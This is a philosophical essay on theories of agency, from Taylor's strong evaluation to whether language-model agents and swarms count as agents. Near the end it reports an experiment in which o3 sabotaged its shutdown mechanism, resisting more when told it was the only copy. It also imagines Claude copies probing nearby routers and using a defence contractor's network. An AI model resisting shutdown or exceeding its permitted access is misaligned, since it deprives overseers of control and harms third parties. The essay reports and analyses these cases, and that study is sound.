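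Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. They recommend reading a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

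### Does agency depend on the observer?

Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the graph includes. One of their examples is a program with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts the reward for each. A detailed graph of the program contains two agents with different goals. The actor aims to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic aims to predict accurately. A coarser graph contains only one agent, whose goal is to get reward.

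Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency in general depends on the reference frame used to judge it. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior commitment, and that the choice of commitment is arbitrary. The four commitments together make up the reference frame.

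- **Boundary:** when someone uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- **Source of action:** a causal model may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.
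- **Adaptation:** a fixed policy does different things in different situations, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but it always does the same thing in the same situation, so in another sense it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

The four claims aren't equally strong. Having to say which system we mean doesn't make the answer relative, just as having to say which saucepan we mean doesn't make it relative whether the saucepan is full. The claim about goals is stronger because it rests on the mathematical result that a utility function giving every outcome the same score is consistent with any behaviour. But that result is about what we can infer from behaviour, and List would say that we should also look inside the system for a state that represents the goal.

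Even if we need a frame to judge agency, the answer within each frame may be a matter of fact. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a machine is an agent may both be right if one is asking about a frozen policy and the other about the policy together with its training.

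*Agency in Physics* (2020) takes the dependence on description further, arguing that to call something an agent is to leave some of its physical links out of the description. A physicist may write that an agent compresses a gas without asking what made the agent do so, although the wind could have compressed it too. This may well explain how physicists use the word, but alone it wouldn't distinguish a mouse from a rock, since we can leave out the causes of what either does.

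For Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, dependence on a frame is unacceptable because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of the system. They look instead at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

- **Class I** systems react without memory, and do no more than scale the input and add noise.
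- **Class II** systems transform the input in a way that may depend on past inputs, but the rule for doing so stays fixed.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, without claiming that all of them are. The classes can still be hard to apply, however. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both switch the heating fully on or off. We also have to decide where a system ends, because a frozen policy seems to belong to Class II, but the same policy together with its training process belongs to Class III.

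### Profiles of agency

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, combines these approaches and defines agency by degrees. On this definition, an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward regards this as essentially equivalent to the extent to which the system adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. But a system can meet the first criterion to a much greater degree than the second. It is very useful to describe a chess program as wanting to capture the queen, although the program can only play chess.

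One solution is to replace the single scale with a profile. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes describing each system along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it involves | Examples with at least a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out some states and avoiding others | All living beings; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without prompting; learning about the world | All animals; a game-playing program trained by reinforcement learning |
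| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Learning to take steps that pay off only later | Intelligent animals such as scrub jays; programs trained by reinforcement learning |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. A bee starts its own flights and moves pollen, while a chess engine that learned by playing against itself may look much further ahead, so neither has more agency overall.

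If efficacy is a dimension of agency, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have less agency, although they may score as high as anyone on the other four dimensions. Some readers will dislike this consequence. We could say instead that the patients' agency is intact but their illness prevents them from exercising it.

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, make a different list. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, name seven capacities:

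1. representing the environment, oneself and the available options
2. having goals
3. working out the expected value of each option
4. choosing between the options
5. planning and monitoring one's own progress
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this more or less without outside control

The larva of a sponge has no real nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks for dust has similarly limited abilities to the larva's. Chai and Railton see no good reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind.

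They don't list efficacy, so locked-in syndrome needn't count as a loss of agency on their account. They do list learning, which Dung divides between autonomy and planning. Dung holds that planning contributes to agency only if it is learned, so a chess program with handwritten rules could search twenty moves ahead without this adding to its agency. Neither list is obviously right. Dung argues for the five dimensions mainly on the ground that they are useful, and leaves open whether they are useful because they capture what agency really is.

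### Can a machine act for reasons?

Only Dung's last dimension, intentionality, corresponds to what philosophers have traditionally meant by agency, and it is the one on which machines have the weakest claim. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some machines do qualify, depending on how they are trained. In supervised learning, the trainers supply the correct output for each input, as when a network learns to label photographs. In reinforcement learning, the system gets rewards for what it does over a series of steps. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how an output now will affect later inputs. A label has no effect on the next photograph, whereas a chess move changes the position the player will face next. A system trained by reinforcement can therefore learn to give up its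 queen to win the game. For Butlin, this is why such systems are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not.

In later work that Dung quotes, Butlin argues that some of these agents also act for reasons. The argument applies to "model-based" systems, which represent both what their actions would lead to and how good those results would be. Suppose a robot fetching a parcel estimates that the left corridor leads to it with probability 0.9 and the right corridor with probability 0.6, and gives the parcel a value of 10. The expected values are 9 and 6, so it goes left. If we tell it that the left corridor is blocked, it recalculates and goes right. A "model-free" robot stores only a value for each turning, learned from past rewards. It would have to go left and fail, perhaps several times, before it changed its route. According to Butlin, the model-based robot acts for a reason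 because it represents facts that count in favour of going left, given its goals, and acts on them.

Psychologists look for the same difference in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing away from the lever, for example by making the rat ill after it eats. If the rat then presses less, even before pressing has brought it any more of the food, it must be connecting the lever with the food and the food with its present value. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

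Dung replies that Butlin has shown only that these systems have goal-directed control, which the account already includes as the higher form of goal-directedness. When I reach for a cup, my brain predicts the results of different arm movements, but I am not aware of these calculations and can't reflect on them. If such calculations were enough for acting for reasons, the behaviour they drive might count as intentional action. Dung therefore requires that the reasons belong to the system. It must have beliefs it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and it must be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them.

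This reply is weaker than it looks. The calculations in my brain aren't my reasons because they belong to only a part of me, and the whole person might have reasons of a different kind. A model-based robot may have no larger self from which its calculations are hidden. Dung also claims only that beliefs and reflection are jointly sufficient for acting for reasons, which leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way. Davidson's account requires only that a suitable belief and desire cause the action in the right way. I seldom reflect on my reasons for pouring coffee, and a toddler who reaches for a biscuit may be unable to reflect on hers. Butlin's robot plausibly acts for reasons in the same sense as the toddler, but nothing in his argument suggests that it could also ask whether its reasons are good ones.

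### What is a threshold for?

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that philosophers should stop looking for a sharp line between agents and everything else, because such a line gets in the way of practical ethical questions. They describe software that attends meetings on a user's behalf and presents the user's main points. If everyone sent such a proxy, meetings as we know them would disappear. To judge whether that would be a loss, we need to know what the proxies can do and how people would respond to them, and merely classifying them as agents or non-agents would help little.

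Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) disagree in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They think being an agent differs in kind from having some agent-like qualities, because we may trust agents and give them responsibilities, whereas we rely on machines. For them, a system is an agent only if some things are "up to" it. Its actions must depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on its repertoire of possible actions and on its environment, and must change these in turn. It must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking open other things. They concluded that the language models of the time did not yet meet this standard.

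This line may not be sharp. If the monkey cracks things open in order to find food, we could say it has found a new way to pursue a goal it already had. Chai and Railton observe that current AI agents already form sub-goals of this kind, while people still set most of the agents' final goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have to explain when a sub-goal becomes a goal in its own right, and that looks like a matter of degree.

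The need for trust doesn't justify the proposed threshold either. A cat passes it easily, but nobody would trust a cat to look after a salmon. Before we give someone responsibility, we want to know whether they understand why some things are wrong and whether they care about our interests, and an agent may lack both that understanding and that concern.

Degrees and dimensions therefore seem better for describing systems, and they let us connect each capacity with the question it bears on. Dung suggests that a system's autonomy, efficacy and planning affect how dangerous it could be if it sought power, while the capacity to endorse one's own interests might matter more to whether we can wrong it. A single score for agency would not separate these capacities. The drawback of treating agency as a matter of degree is that calling something an agent tells us very little, since even a vacuum cleaner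 has some agency.

We still need yes-or-no answers for some purposes, and we can set a threshold on a continuous scale without assuming that it marks a natural boundary. Blood alcohol varies continuously, but the law sets a limit for drivers because courts have to decide who was fit to drive, and it can set a lower limit for pilots. Similarly, a hospital might require much more planning and self-monitoring from a machine that adjusts doses than from one that schedules appointments.

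Blame is harder to treat this way, because high scores on some dimensions don't make up for lacking the relevant capacity. On either list, the toddler who pulled the handbrake lever has far more agency than a thermostat, but the toddler isn't even slightly to blame for the broken fence, having been unable to judge whether pulling the lever was wrong.

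## What makes something an agent on the volitional view?

Charles Taylor thinks that human agents are distinguished by their ability to ask whether a desire is worth acting on. The toddler who pulled the handbrake lever wanted to pull it, but couldn't ask this. In *What is human agency?*, which he first published in 1976 as "Responsibility for Self" and revised for his 1985 *Philosophical Papers*, Taylor asks what we attribute to ourselves as agents that we wouldn't attribute to animals. He starts from an answer the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave in 1971.

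### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's answer was that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to stop wanting cigarettes. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in "second-order volitions", which are wishes about which desire should move us to act. A doctor who treats addicts might wish to feel their craving in order to understand it, without any wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

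Suppose two people are addicted to the same drug. One hates the addiction and struggles against it, but the craving is too strong. The other may be just as clever at getting the drug, and may have conflicting desires about taking it, but doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt called the indifferent addict a "wanton" and counted only the struggling addict as a person. On his account, the struggling addict still lacks free will, because the desire that moves her is not the one she wants to be moved by. Richard Holton explains in the lecture notes *Frankfurt II* that Frankfurt classed all children and non-human animals as wantons. Holton finds this a bit stipulative, since we would presumably still call an adult without second-order volitions a person.

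Frankfurt didn't require these volitions to express a moral judgment. A man might want his ambition to overcome his laziness for no particular reason. We could then ask why this wish has more authority than the laziness, since both are just things he wants. Taylor thinks Frankfurt left out the fact that we often judge our desires by standards that don't depend on what we happen to want.

### Two ways to give up cake

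Taylor distinguishes weak evaluation, in which we ask which option will best satisfy our desires, from strong evaluation, in which we judge the desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. One of his examples is a man who can't stop eating cream cakes. The man may only weigh the pleasure of another cake against the harm to his health and the other things he enjoys, and refuse it if the harm is greater. But he may also think that someone who wrecks his health for cake isn't admirable, and want to be a person who governs his appetites.

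Either way, he has a reason to refuse the cake and may wish that he didn't crave it, so Frankfurt's second-order desires don't distinguish the two ways of thinking. Taylor distinguishes them by imagining a drug that would let the man eat rich food without harming his health. The harm would fall from 8 to 0, and a man who cared only about satisfaction should take the drug and carry on eating. But no drug would let him give in to every craving and also have the dignity of self-control, because someone who gives in to every craving lacks self-control by definition.

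Weakly evaluated options conflict only because of circumstances. If a swimming pool closes at two, someone may have to choose between lunch and a swim, and longer opening hours would remove the conflict. No change in circumstances would allow a soldier to desert out of fear and also act courageously, since we understand courage partly by its contrast with cowardice.

The standard needn't be moral. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, points out that Taylor also allowed aesthetic standards, and that we can evaluate emotions, goals and whole ways of life as well as desires. Someone may be embarrassed by a taste for sentimental films without thinking it wrong to watch them.

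Taylor can make strong evaluation sound vain. He writes, in a passage that Dai quotes, of avoiding a cowardly act "because I want to be a courageous and honourable human being". But a woman who rescues a drowning child while thinking mainly about her own honour is thinking about the wrong thing. Meijer has a better example, in which someone eating ice cream on a beach sees a child drowning and gives up the ice cream because saving a life is worth more. That judgment is about the child, though it also reveals what kind of person the rescuer is, whether or not she is thinking about that.

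### Sartre's student

We might suppose we create these standards by choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who came to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his brother had died in the war and his mother now lived only for him. Sartre thought no moral theory could settle the matter, and told him he was free and should choose.

Taylor objects to the idea of a "radical choice", one that creates our values and so can't be grounded in reasons. He doesn't claim that the student could have worked out the answer. The student is torn because he already recognises that his mother and his country both have a claim on him. If his own choice had created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one void. He could also create an equally agonising dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream, and then cancel it.

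Taylor adds that a radical choice wouldn't be a strong evaluation. If the student has no reasons, he is going with whatever he feels like, as when we pick a flavour of ice cream. If he does have reasons, he is relying on standards that this choice didn't create. Meijer reports that Taylor had long worried that the word "evaluation" suggests our values result from our own activity of evaluating, and that in 1994 he called using it a mistake. Dai's label "volitional" has a similar drawback, because it suggests that the will matters most, whereas Taylor thinks some things matter regardless of what we will.

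Taylor applied the same reasoning to the modern ideal of being true to oneself. City Journal's *Charles Taylor at 90* describes his idea that we choose within "horizons of significance", which are significant only if we see their values as partly independent of us. In one of Taylor's examples, a person can't make wiggling their toes in warm mud the most important thing in life just by deciding that it is.

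The philosopher Paul Johnston replied that a goal can serve as a standard for our other desires without being independent of us. Someone who wants to be famous can judge every other desire by whether it helps, and still admit that wanting fame is only a product of temperament and upbringing. Johnston thinks we could regard all our values this way. Taylor would ask whether we would be content to lose those values. Most of us wouldn't mind losing our taste for ice cream, but we would be horrified at the thought of no longer caring whether people are tortured.

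This is a good argument about how we regard our values, but it doesn't establish that anything outside us makes them correct. We might be horrified at losing our concern for victims of torture simply because we now have that concern. Taylor later made the stronger claim that strong evaluations "track some reality", although Meijer describes Taylor's views on what this commits us to as highly tentative. For an account of agency, it may be enough that people treat their judgments of worth as possibly mistaken, which they could do even if there were no moral facts.

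### Responsibility for what we become

Taylor thinks we are responsible for our values, even if we don't create them by choosing them, because we have to interpret them. We usually begin with a vague sense of what matters and try to put it into words. Suppose a man never contradicts his boss and thinks of this as tact. One day he lets a colleague take the blame for the boss's mistake, and it occurs to him that what he has been calling tact is cowardice. He could be wrong about this, just as he may have been deceiving himself before. But his new description also changes him, because he can no longer keep quiet with the same easy conscience. On Taylor's view, our descriptions of our motives partly shape those motives, and we are responsible for the people we become because we can always reconsider the descriptions.

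The man might go further and wonder whether courage is as important as his parents taught him. He has no neutral standard for comparing courage with loyalty or peace of mind, since any standard would already assume some view of what matters. He can only examine his experience and stay open to describing it differently.

Unlike responsibility for a broken fence, this kind of responsibility does not require damage. A person could be responsible for having become callous even if the callousness never harmed anyone. Such responsibility also seems to vary with people's opportunities to reconsider their attitudes. Someone who grew up among admirers of cruelty, and never met anyone who thought differently, had much less chance to do so.

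### The person as a planner

Taylor mainly argues against a common idea of how people are superior to other animals. *The concept of a person*, another essay in the 1985 collection, describes two rival conceptions of a person. On the one Taylor rejects, a person's choices are better when the calculation behind them is clearer and more complex. On this view, a person and a fox both want things like food and safety, but the person is better at planning how to get them.

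Taylor objects that some things matter to people that couldn't matter to a fox. A woman might be ashamed of having joined in when other children bullied a classmate, even though nobody else remembers it and it will never have any consequences for her. To feel this shame, a fox would need some idea of what it would have been to behave decently, which it couldn't get from a better map of the countryside or better estimates of risk.

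A defender of the planner can reply by adding dignity to the list of goals. If the cake eater gives his dignity a value of 100 and the cake a value of 5, he should refuse the cake with or without the drug. This reply is right about what he will choose. But he still had to settle on those values, and a strong evaluator can ask whether they are right, which he can't find out from the same calculation.

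Taylor finds a similar gap in utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much happiness as possible. Utilitarians officially recognise only desires and amounts of satisfaction. But Meijer explains that they also treat concern for everyone's happiness as something we ought to feel, whether or not we do. They are therefore strong evaluators about benevolence. Taylor thinks a complete utilitarian, who only ever weighed satisfactions, would be "an impossibly shallow character".

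Taylor's conception of a person also includes a set of capacities: a sense of self, a notion of the past and future, and the ability to hold values and adopt life-plans. These must originate in the person's own point of view. He adds that a person can be addressed and can reply, which comes close to Pettit's idea of a conversable agent. But for Pettit, an agent that can give its word and keep it counts as a person, whereas Taylor also requires that things matter to it.

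### Payroll and pi

A machine can perform a task without the task mattering to it. In an example that Dai quotes, Taylor considers a computer that is calculating a company's payroll. We say it is calculating the payroll because that is what its designers and users want it to do. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Its purpose is only derivative, meaning that it depends on what its designers or users want from it. People and animals have original purposes, which are theirs whatever anyone else wants from them.

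What a pocket calculator's output represents depends on its user. Suppose it multiplies 40 by 20 and displays 800. For an employer paying £20 an hour, that may be someone's wages for a forty-hour week. For a gardener with a lawn forty metres by twenty, it is the number of square metres of turf to buy. Nothing inside the calculator determines which of these the number represents. By contrast, a cat stalking a mouse is after the mouse whether the cat's owner keeps it for company or to protect the grain.

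The farm cat also has a derivative purpose, pest control, which it knows nothing about. A nurse serves the hospital's purposes and has purposes of her own. So the fact that somebody uses something doesn't show that it lacks original purposes.

An "original" purpose also need not begin with the being that has it. On Taylor's test, a purpose is original if we could still attribute it to that being without mentioning designers or users. A girl may love music only because her parents taught her to, but the love is hers if she would still feel it after they lost interest. We will need to distinguish where a purpose came from and whose it is now when we ask whether training could give a language model purposes of its own.

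Dennett rejected the distinction. He argued that natural selection designed us much as engineers design machines, so our purposes are derivative as well. Taylor could reply that the computer's task depends on what the company using it wants, but natural selection wants nothing from us, so our purposes can't be derivative in that way.

Pettit's table-tidying robot is a harder case for Taylor. Its owner can't turn it into a machine for knocking bottles over by thinking about it differently, and it would keep setting them upright even if everyone forgot why they had bought it. If it still has no original purpose, that must be because nothing matters to it, and it is no worse off when a bottle stays on its side. A defender of the mechanistic view will ask what "mattering" adds to the robot's persistence. We can't learn this from the payroll example, because the computer has no such persistence.

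### Where the standards come from

We learn words like "courageous" and "degrading" from other people, along with a sense of when they apply. In 1800, a British officer who refused a duel risked being thought a coward, and might have thought himself one, while an officer who accepted a duel today would look ridiculous.

Taylor calls this shared background a framework, and argues in his 1989 book *Sources of the Self* that nobody can do without one. Daniel Chernilo explains in *Strong Evaluations* that frameworks are specific to a culture and that people form them in dialogue. Taylor writes in *Precis of Sources of the Self* (1994) that even our understanding of what an agent is varies over history and is closely connected with our social existence.

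Taylor drew political conclusions from this. In *Atomism*, an essay in the second volume of the *Philosophical Papers*, he argues that people develop the ability to choose their own way of life only in a certain kind of society, so anyone who values that ability has a reason to help sustain such a society. He is objecting to political theories that begin with individuals who already know what they want and ask why they should accept the authority of a state.

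The distinction between weak and strong evaluation can also affect the law. In *Charles Taylor*, a tribute for Taylor's 85th birthday, Jocelyn Maclure describes the view, developed jointly with Taylor, that freedom of conscience should protect the beliefs and commitments that give people's lives meaning, whether religious or secular. If a prison served pork, for example, a Muslim prisoner and an ethical vegetarian could both claim a different meal on this principle, but a prisoner who merely disliked the taste could not.

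Communities can also teach people to despise themselves. A girl might learn that ambition is unbecoming in a woman and sincerely judge her own ambition shameful. This is strong evaluation, but it hardly makes her freer. Taylor can answer that a culture usually contains competing values. If the girl has also learned that it is wrong to waste a talent, she can use that belief to question what she was told about ambition. How well this works depends on what else her community has taught her.

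### Plato and Aristotle

Dai's pairing of the volitional view with Aristotle is mostly convincing. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that to be just, a person must do what a just person would do, choose the act for its own sake, and do it from a settled character. He holds people responsible for their characters because they form those characters through repeated action. But he also says that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Taken by itself, that remark fits the planner better than the strong evaluator.

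The pairing of the mechanistic view with Plato is less secure. The *Protagoras* does present a planner. Socrates suggests that we choose badly because nearby pleasures look larger than distant ones, and that an art of measurement would correct the error. In the *Republic*, however, Plato describes Leontius, who passes some corpses and longs to look at them, but is disgusted with himself for it. He struggles for a while, then runs up to the bodies and curses his own eyes. Leontius resembles Frankfurt's struggling addict, and his disgust is a strong evaluation of his desire.

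In the *Phaedo*, Socrates complains about philosophers who would explain why he is sitting in prison by describing his bones and sinews. He says the real reason is that he thought it best to stay and accept his sentence. *Self-Understanding and Self-Interpretation* compares Socrates with Taylor and presents them as allies against reducing people to mechanical or biological processes.

Dai links Plato with the mechanistic view because Plato believed in a good that is independent of us and determines what we ought to do. But Taylor also thinks that we answer to standards independent of our desires, so this belief can't be what separates the two views of agency. List and Pettit's three conditions don't mention the good, and a robot built to knock bottles over could meet them as well as one built to set them upright. The dispute over whether ethics is mainly a matter of knowledge or of practice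 is separate from the dispute over what makes something an agent.

### Do people evaluate strongly enough?

The philosopher of mind Owen Flanagan doubted in 1996 that strong evaluation is necessary for being a person. We scratch when we itch, and even people who care a great deal about ethics may plan their holidays around what they would enjoy. Many people seem to do little strong evaluation if it means ethical reflection. But if it includes any ranking of desires as better or worse, a snob convinced that her clothes are superior is also a strong evaluator.

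Meijer replies that Taylor never meant every choice to involve strong evaluation. To show what a human life would lack without judgments of worth, Taylor imagines a person who only ever weighs satisfactions. Meijer accepts that the snob is a strong evaluator, since she thinks her style is really superior and doesn't merely like it. He also regards Flanagan's criticism as a symptom of the outlook Taylor opposes, but that doesn't show the criticism is wrong.

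Taylor still has to say how much reflection strong evaluation requires. He credits the strong evaluator with "articulacy about depth", which suggests someone who can explain why one way of living is better than another. Plenty of adults can't do that or have never tried. Elsewhere he describes strong evaluation as a background of distinctions that people may rely on without stating them. A farm worker who never talks about virtue, but is furious with himself for breaking a promise to a neighbour, has that background. This broader reading makes it much more plausible that nearly all adults are strong evaluators, but it also makes strong evaluation less demanding than Taylor's praise of articulacy suggests.

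### Infants, cats and "full" agency

A newborn baby can't judge its desires, however broadly we define strong evaluation, and neither can some people with advanced dementia. Taylor allows for this by requiring only that a person be the kind of being that is capable of such things in principle, "however damaged these capacities may be in practice". The baby and the patient therefore count as persons because of the kind of being they are, not because of what they can do now. List and Pettit, who define a person by what it can do, would need another way to include them. A critic could also ask why the patient's status should depend on abilities that other human beings have and the patient has lost.

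Cats aren't persons by this standard, but Taylor doesn't deny that they are agents. He says that things matter to agents, and that both animals and human beings have original purposes. He presents Frankfurt as asking what distinguishes human agents from other kinds of agent, which assumes that there are other kinds.

Taylor isn't consistent about what strong evaluation is necessary for. He connects it with being a "full human agent", with being a person or a self, and with "undamaged" personhood. "Full" and "undamaged" might describe an ideal that people can fall short of, and his remark about the shallow utilitarian sounds like a criticism of how someone lives. But he also calls strong evaluation essential to human agency, which would be too strong a claim if strong evaluation were only part of living well. It also can't be necessary for every kind of agency, because then cats wouldn't be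 agents. The most plausible reading is that strong evaluation is necessary for being a person, with the allowance Taylor makes for infants and people with damaged capacities.

On the volitional view, an agent differs from a tool in having original purpose, and a person is an agent that is also capable of strong evaluation. Dai argues that AI systems lack both. A machine that lacked only strong evaluation would still be an agent, like the cat, so her conclusion that AI systems aren't agents depends on showing that they have no purposes of their own.

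## Do language models meet the mechanistic conditions?

For List and Pettit, a system is an agent if it represents its environment, has goals, and acts when the two don't match. Unlike Taylor, they don't require its purposes to be its own. To apply their conditions to language models, we first have to decide which system we are asking about.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT model and send a cluster of small, cheap Qwen models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude listed in the logs. We could count the eighteen Claudes as one agent,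 since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

### Which thing is the agent?

The same question applies on a smaller scale to the system that bought the train ticket to Leeds, where at least five things could be the agent. In the table, "activations" are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text.

| Candidate | Does it represent its situation? | Does it have a goal? | Does it act? |
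|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network (the file of weights) | It stores general facts, but nothing about Friday's trains | Only general tendencies from training | Not until a program runs it |
| One conversation | Yes, in the growing text and the activations | Yes, the user's request | Only by producing text |
| The assistant character | Only within some conversation | Yes, such as being helpful | Only within some conversation |
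| The LLM agent (model, loop, tools, notes and task) | Yes, including the search results | Yes, a cheap ticket | Yes, it pays |
| A swarm of LLM agents | Depends on how its members share information | Depends on whether they work towards one result | Yes, through its members |

One reason to doubt that a model's weights are the agent is that they serve thousands of conversations at once. The same weights may be helping one user sell a house for as much as possible and another buy it for as little as possible. An agent with both users' goals would want the price to be both high and low, whereas the goal within each conversation is consistent. The fact that weights do nothing while stored on a disk is a weaker reason for doubt, because a sleeping person doesn't do much either.

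The assistant character, the helpful and polite persona that training produces, has the same general aim of helping the user in both conversations, so it doesn't contradict itself. But two solicitors at one firm may follow the same code of conduct while negotiating against each other, and we wouldn't conclude that they were one person.

Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals. They describe identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. But if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, they will shift blame and money between them, and the law must treat them as one. They note that some goals are hard to share. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly,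 two copies of a helpful model would have one goal if each aimed only at the user being helped, and two if each aimed to be the one who helps.

Arbel and colleagues find a hint about whether models care about their copies in an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Several models resisted more after the researchers added that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a self-interested concern to their copies. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that human writing contains many stories in which a machine fights for its survival, and a sentence about never running again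 makes the prompt more like one of them. The experiment shows that the wording affected the behaviour, but it doesn't establish where one agent ends and another begins.

Even if we settle on the LLM agent, it may not stay the same agent for long. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose ways to measure this. To test continuity, they might tell an agent that its assigned number is 2934 and ask for the number several steps later. To test recovery, they disturb the agent with a misleading prompt, try to correct it, and compute

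recovery = 1 − (distance from the original after correction) / (distance from the original after disturbance),

with a minimum of zero. If the disturbance moves the agent's description of itself 0.4 units from the original, and the correction brings it back to within 0.1, recovery is 0.75. In their experiments, the descriptions that simulated agents gave of themselves drifted further from the starting description as the interactions went on.

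Drift of this kind would matter most if an agent's goals drifted too. I might describe myself differently to a colleague and to a doctor while still planning to catch the same train. An LLM agent could even survive the replacement of its underlying model halfway through a project. The new model could read the old one's notes and finish the job, as a company can complete a contract after its whole staff has changed. So for questions about particular tasks, the LLM agent seems a better unit of analysis than the network inside it.

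### Swarms, crowds and the Catholic Church

List and Pettit designed their conditions for groups, so the conditions should also apply to a swarm. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an October 2026 conversation, Franklin, who researches agent safety at Google DeepMind, asks List about this. List calls group agents the first artificial agents and gives the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that survive. He contrasts them with a crowd flowing through a public space, which may have properties that none of its members has but isn't organised enough to be an agent.

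A swarm can also be very good at something without being an agent. List describes a study from the 1990s by Nicholas Miller, who marked multiple-choice exams and then invented an extra student whose answer to each question was the one that the class had given most often. This imaginary student did much better than the average real one. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, explains why. If three voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

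0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But Miller's extra student was only a way of counting answers. It wanted nothing and would not have tried a different approach if its marks had been poor.

If a thousand copies of a model answer a question separately and a program picks the most common answer, the copies are like Miller's class. They may benefit even less from voting than the class does, because copies with the same weights are likely to make the same mistakes. A group looks much more like a company if one model divides up a job, records what the others report, notices when two reports conflict and sends one of them back to check, because the group then has a shared representation and a shared goal, and adjusts its actions when they fail.

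The swarm would also face the voting paradox that List and Pettit found in courts. One majority of the models could hold that a network is open, and a different majority that its owner allows public use, while most of the models deny that the swarm may use it. The swarm therefore needs some procedure for keeping its views consistent.

Some collections of agents will lack any such procedure. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, distinguishes a swarm with one owner from a coming world where agents with different owners bargain with one another. He argues that a single model is the wrong scale to study there, because people are affected by the outcome of many exchanges. That seems right, but the larger system needn't be an agent. If thousands of shopping agents drive up the price of hotel rooms, the market has produced a result that nobody aimed for. Under List's conditions, that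 market would be more like the crowd than the Church.

### What does a language model represent?

Dai doubts that the mechanistic view tells us much about ethics, but she accepts that a highly capable language model plausibly meets all three of the view's conditions. She says the weights represent what the network learned in pretraining and the activations represent the current context. She also describes a model that controls a robot arm. It represents the scene through its camera input, has the goal "move the bowl to the sink", and picks up the bowl.

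One objection is that a text-only network represents words, not the things they refer to. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, use the linguistic anthropologist Paul Kockelman's distinction between "co-text", the neighbouring words, and "context", which includes the things the words refer to. A language model has co-text but little or no context. One reply is that people often depend on words too. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, consider someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. That person hasn't seen any rain either, and a functionalist would say that the inference is the same however the information arrived. Barandiaran and Almendros reject functionalism, but they agree that language models do well by its standards.

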